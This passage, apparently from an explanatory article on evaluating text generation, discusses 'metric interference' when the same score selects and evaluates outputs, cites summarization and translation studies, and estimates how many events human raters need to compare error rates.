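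Testing on new examples removes the effect of luck, but the score still misses the same kinds of errors. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) uses the term "metric interference" for cases in which the same score is used both to shape a system's output and to evaluate it. The interference is direct when the score is used to pick among finished texts, and indirect when it influences the model's weights through the training data or tuning. According to the paper, direct interference is likely to distort the results more.

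Aharoni's filtered version shows how large the indirect effect might be. The same entailment model filtered its training data, chose its checkpoint and measured the result. The share of summaries that the entailment model scored as supported was 12 percentage points higher than for the plain version chosen by ROUGE. Human raters also found an improvement, but of only eight points, so the automatic score overstated it by half.

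The usual precaution is to evaluate with a different score from the one used for selection. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used one neural score only to choose among translations, judged the results with five others, and added human ratings for English to Japanese. This safeguard is weak when the scores are alike, as MetricX and XCOMET-XXL are. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* also found interference between correlated scores. Wang and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results, because the checkers that measured the improvement resemble the ones that selected the sentences.

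Human readers are a better final check, and they don't have to read much if the difference is large. To confirm that setting C, with a true error rate of 7%, makes fewer mistakes than setting A, with 16%, they would need to check about 190 events from each, or about 22 hockey reports. Telling C from B would take about 1,350 events from each, so the developer could decide that the difference isn't worth the reading and choose whichever of the two produces better writing.
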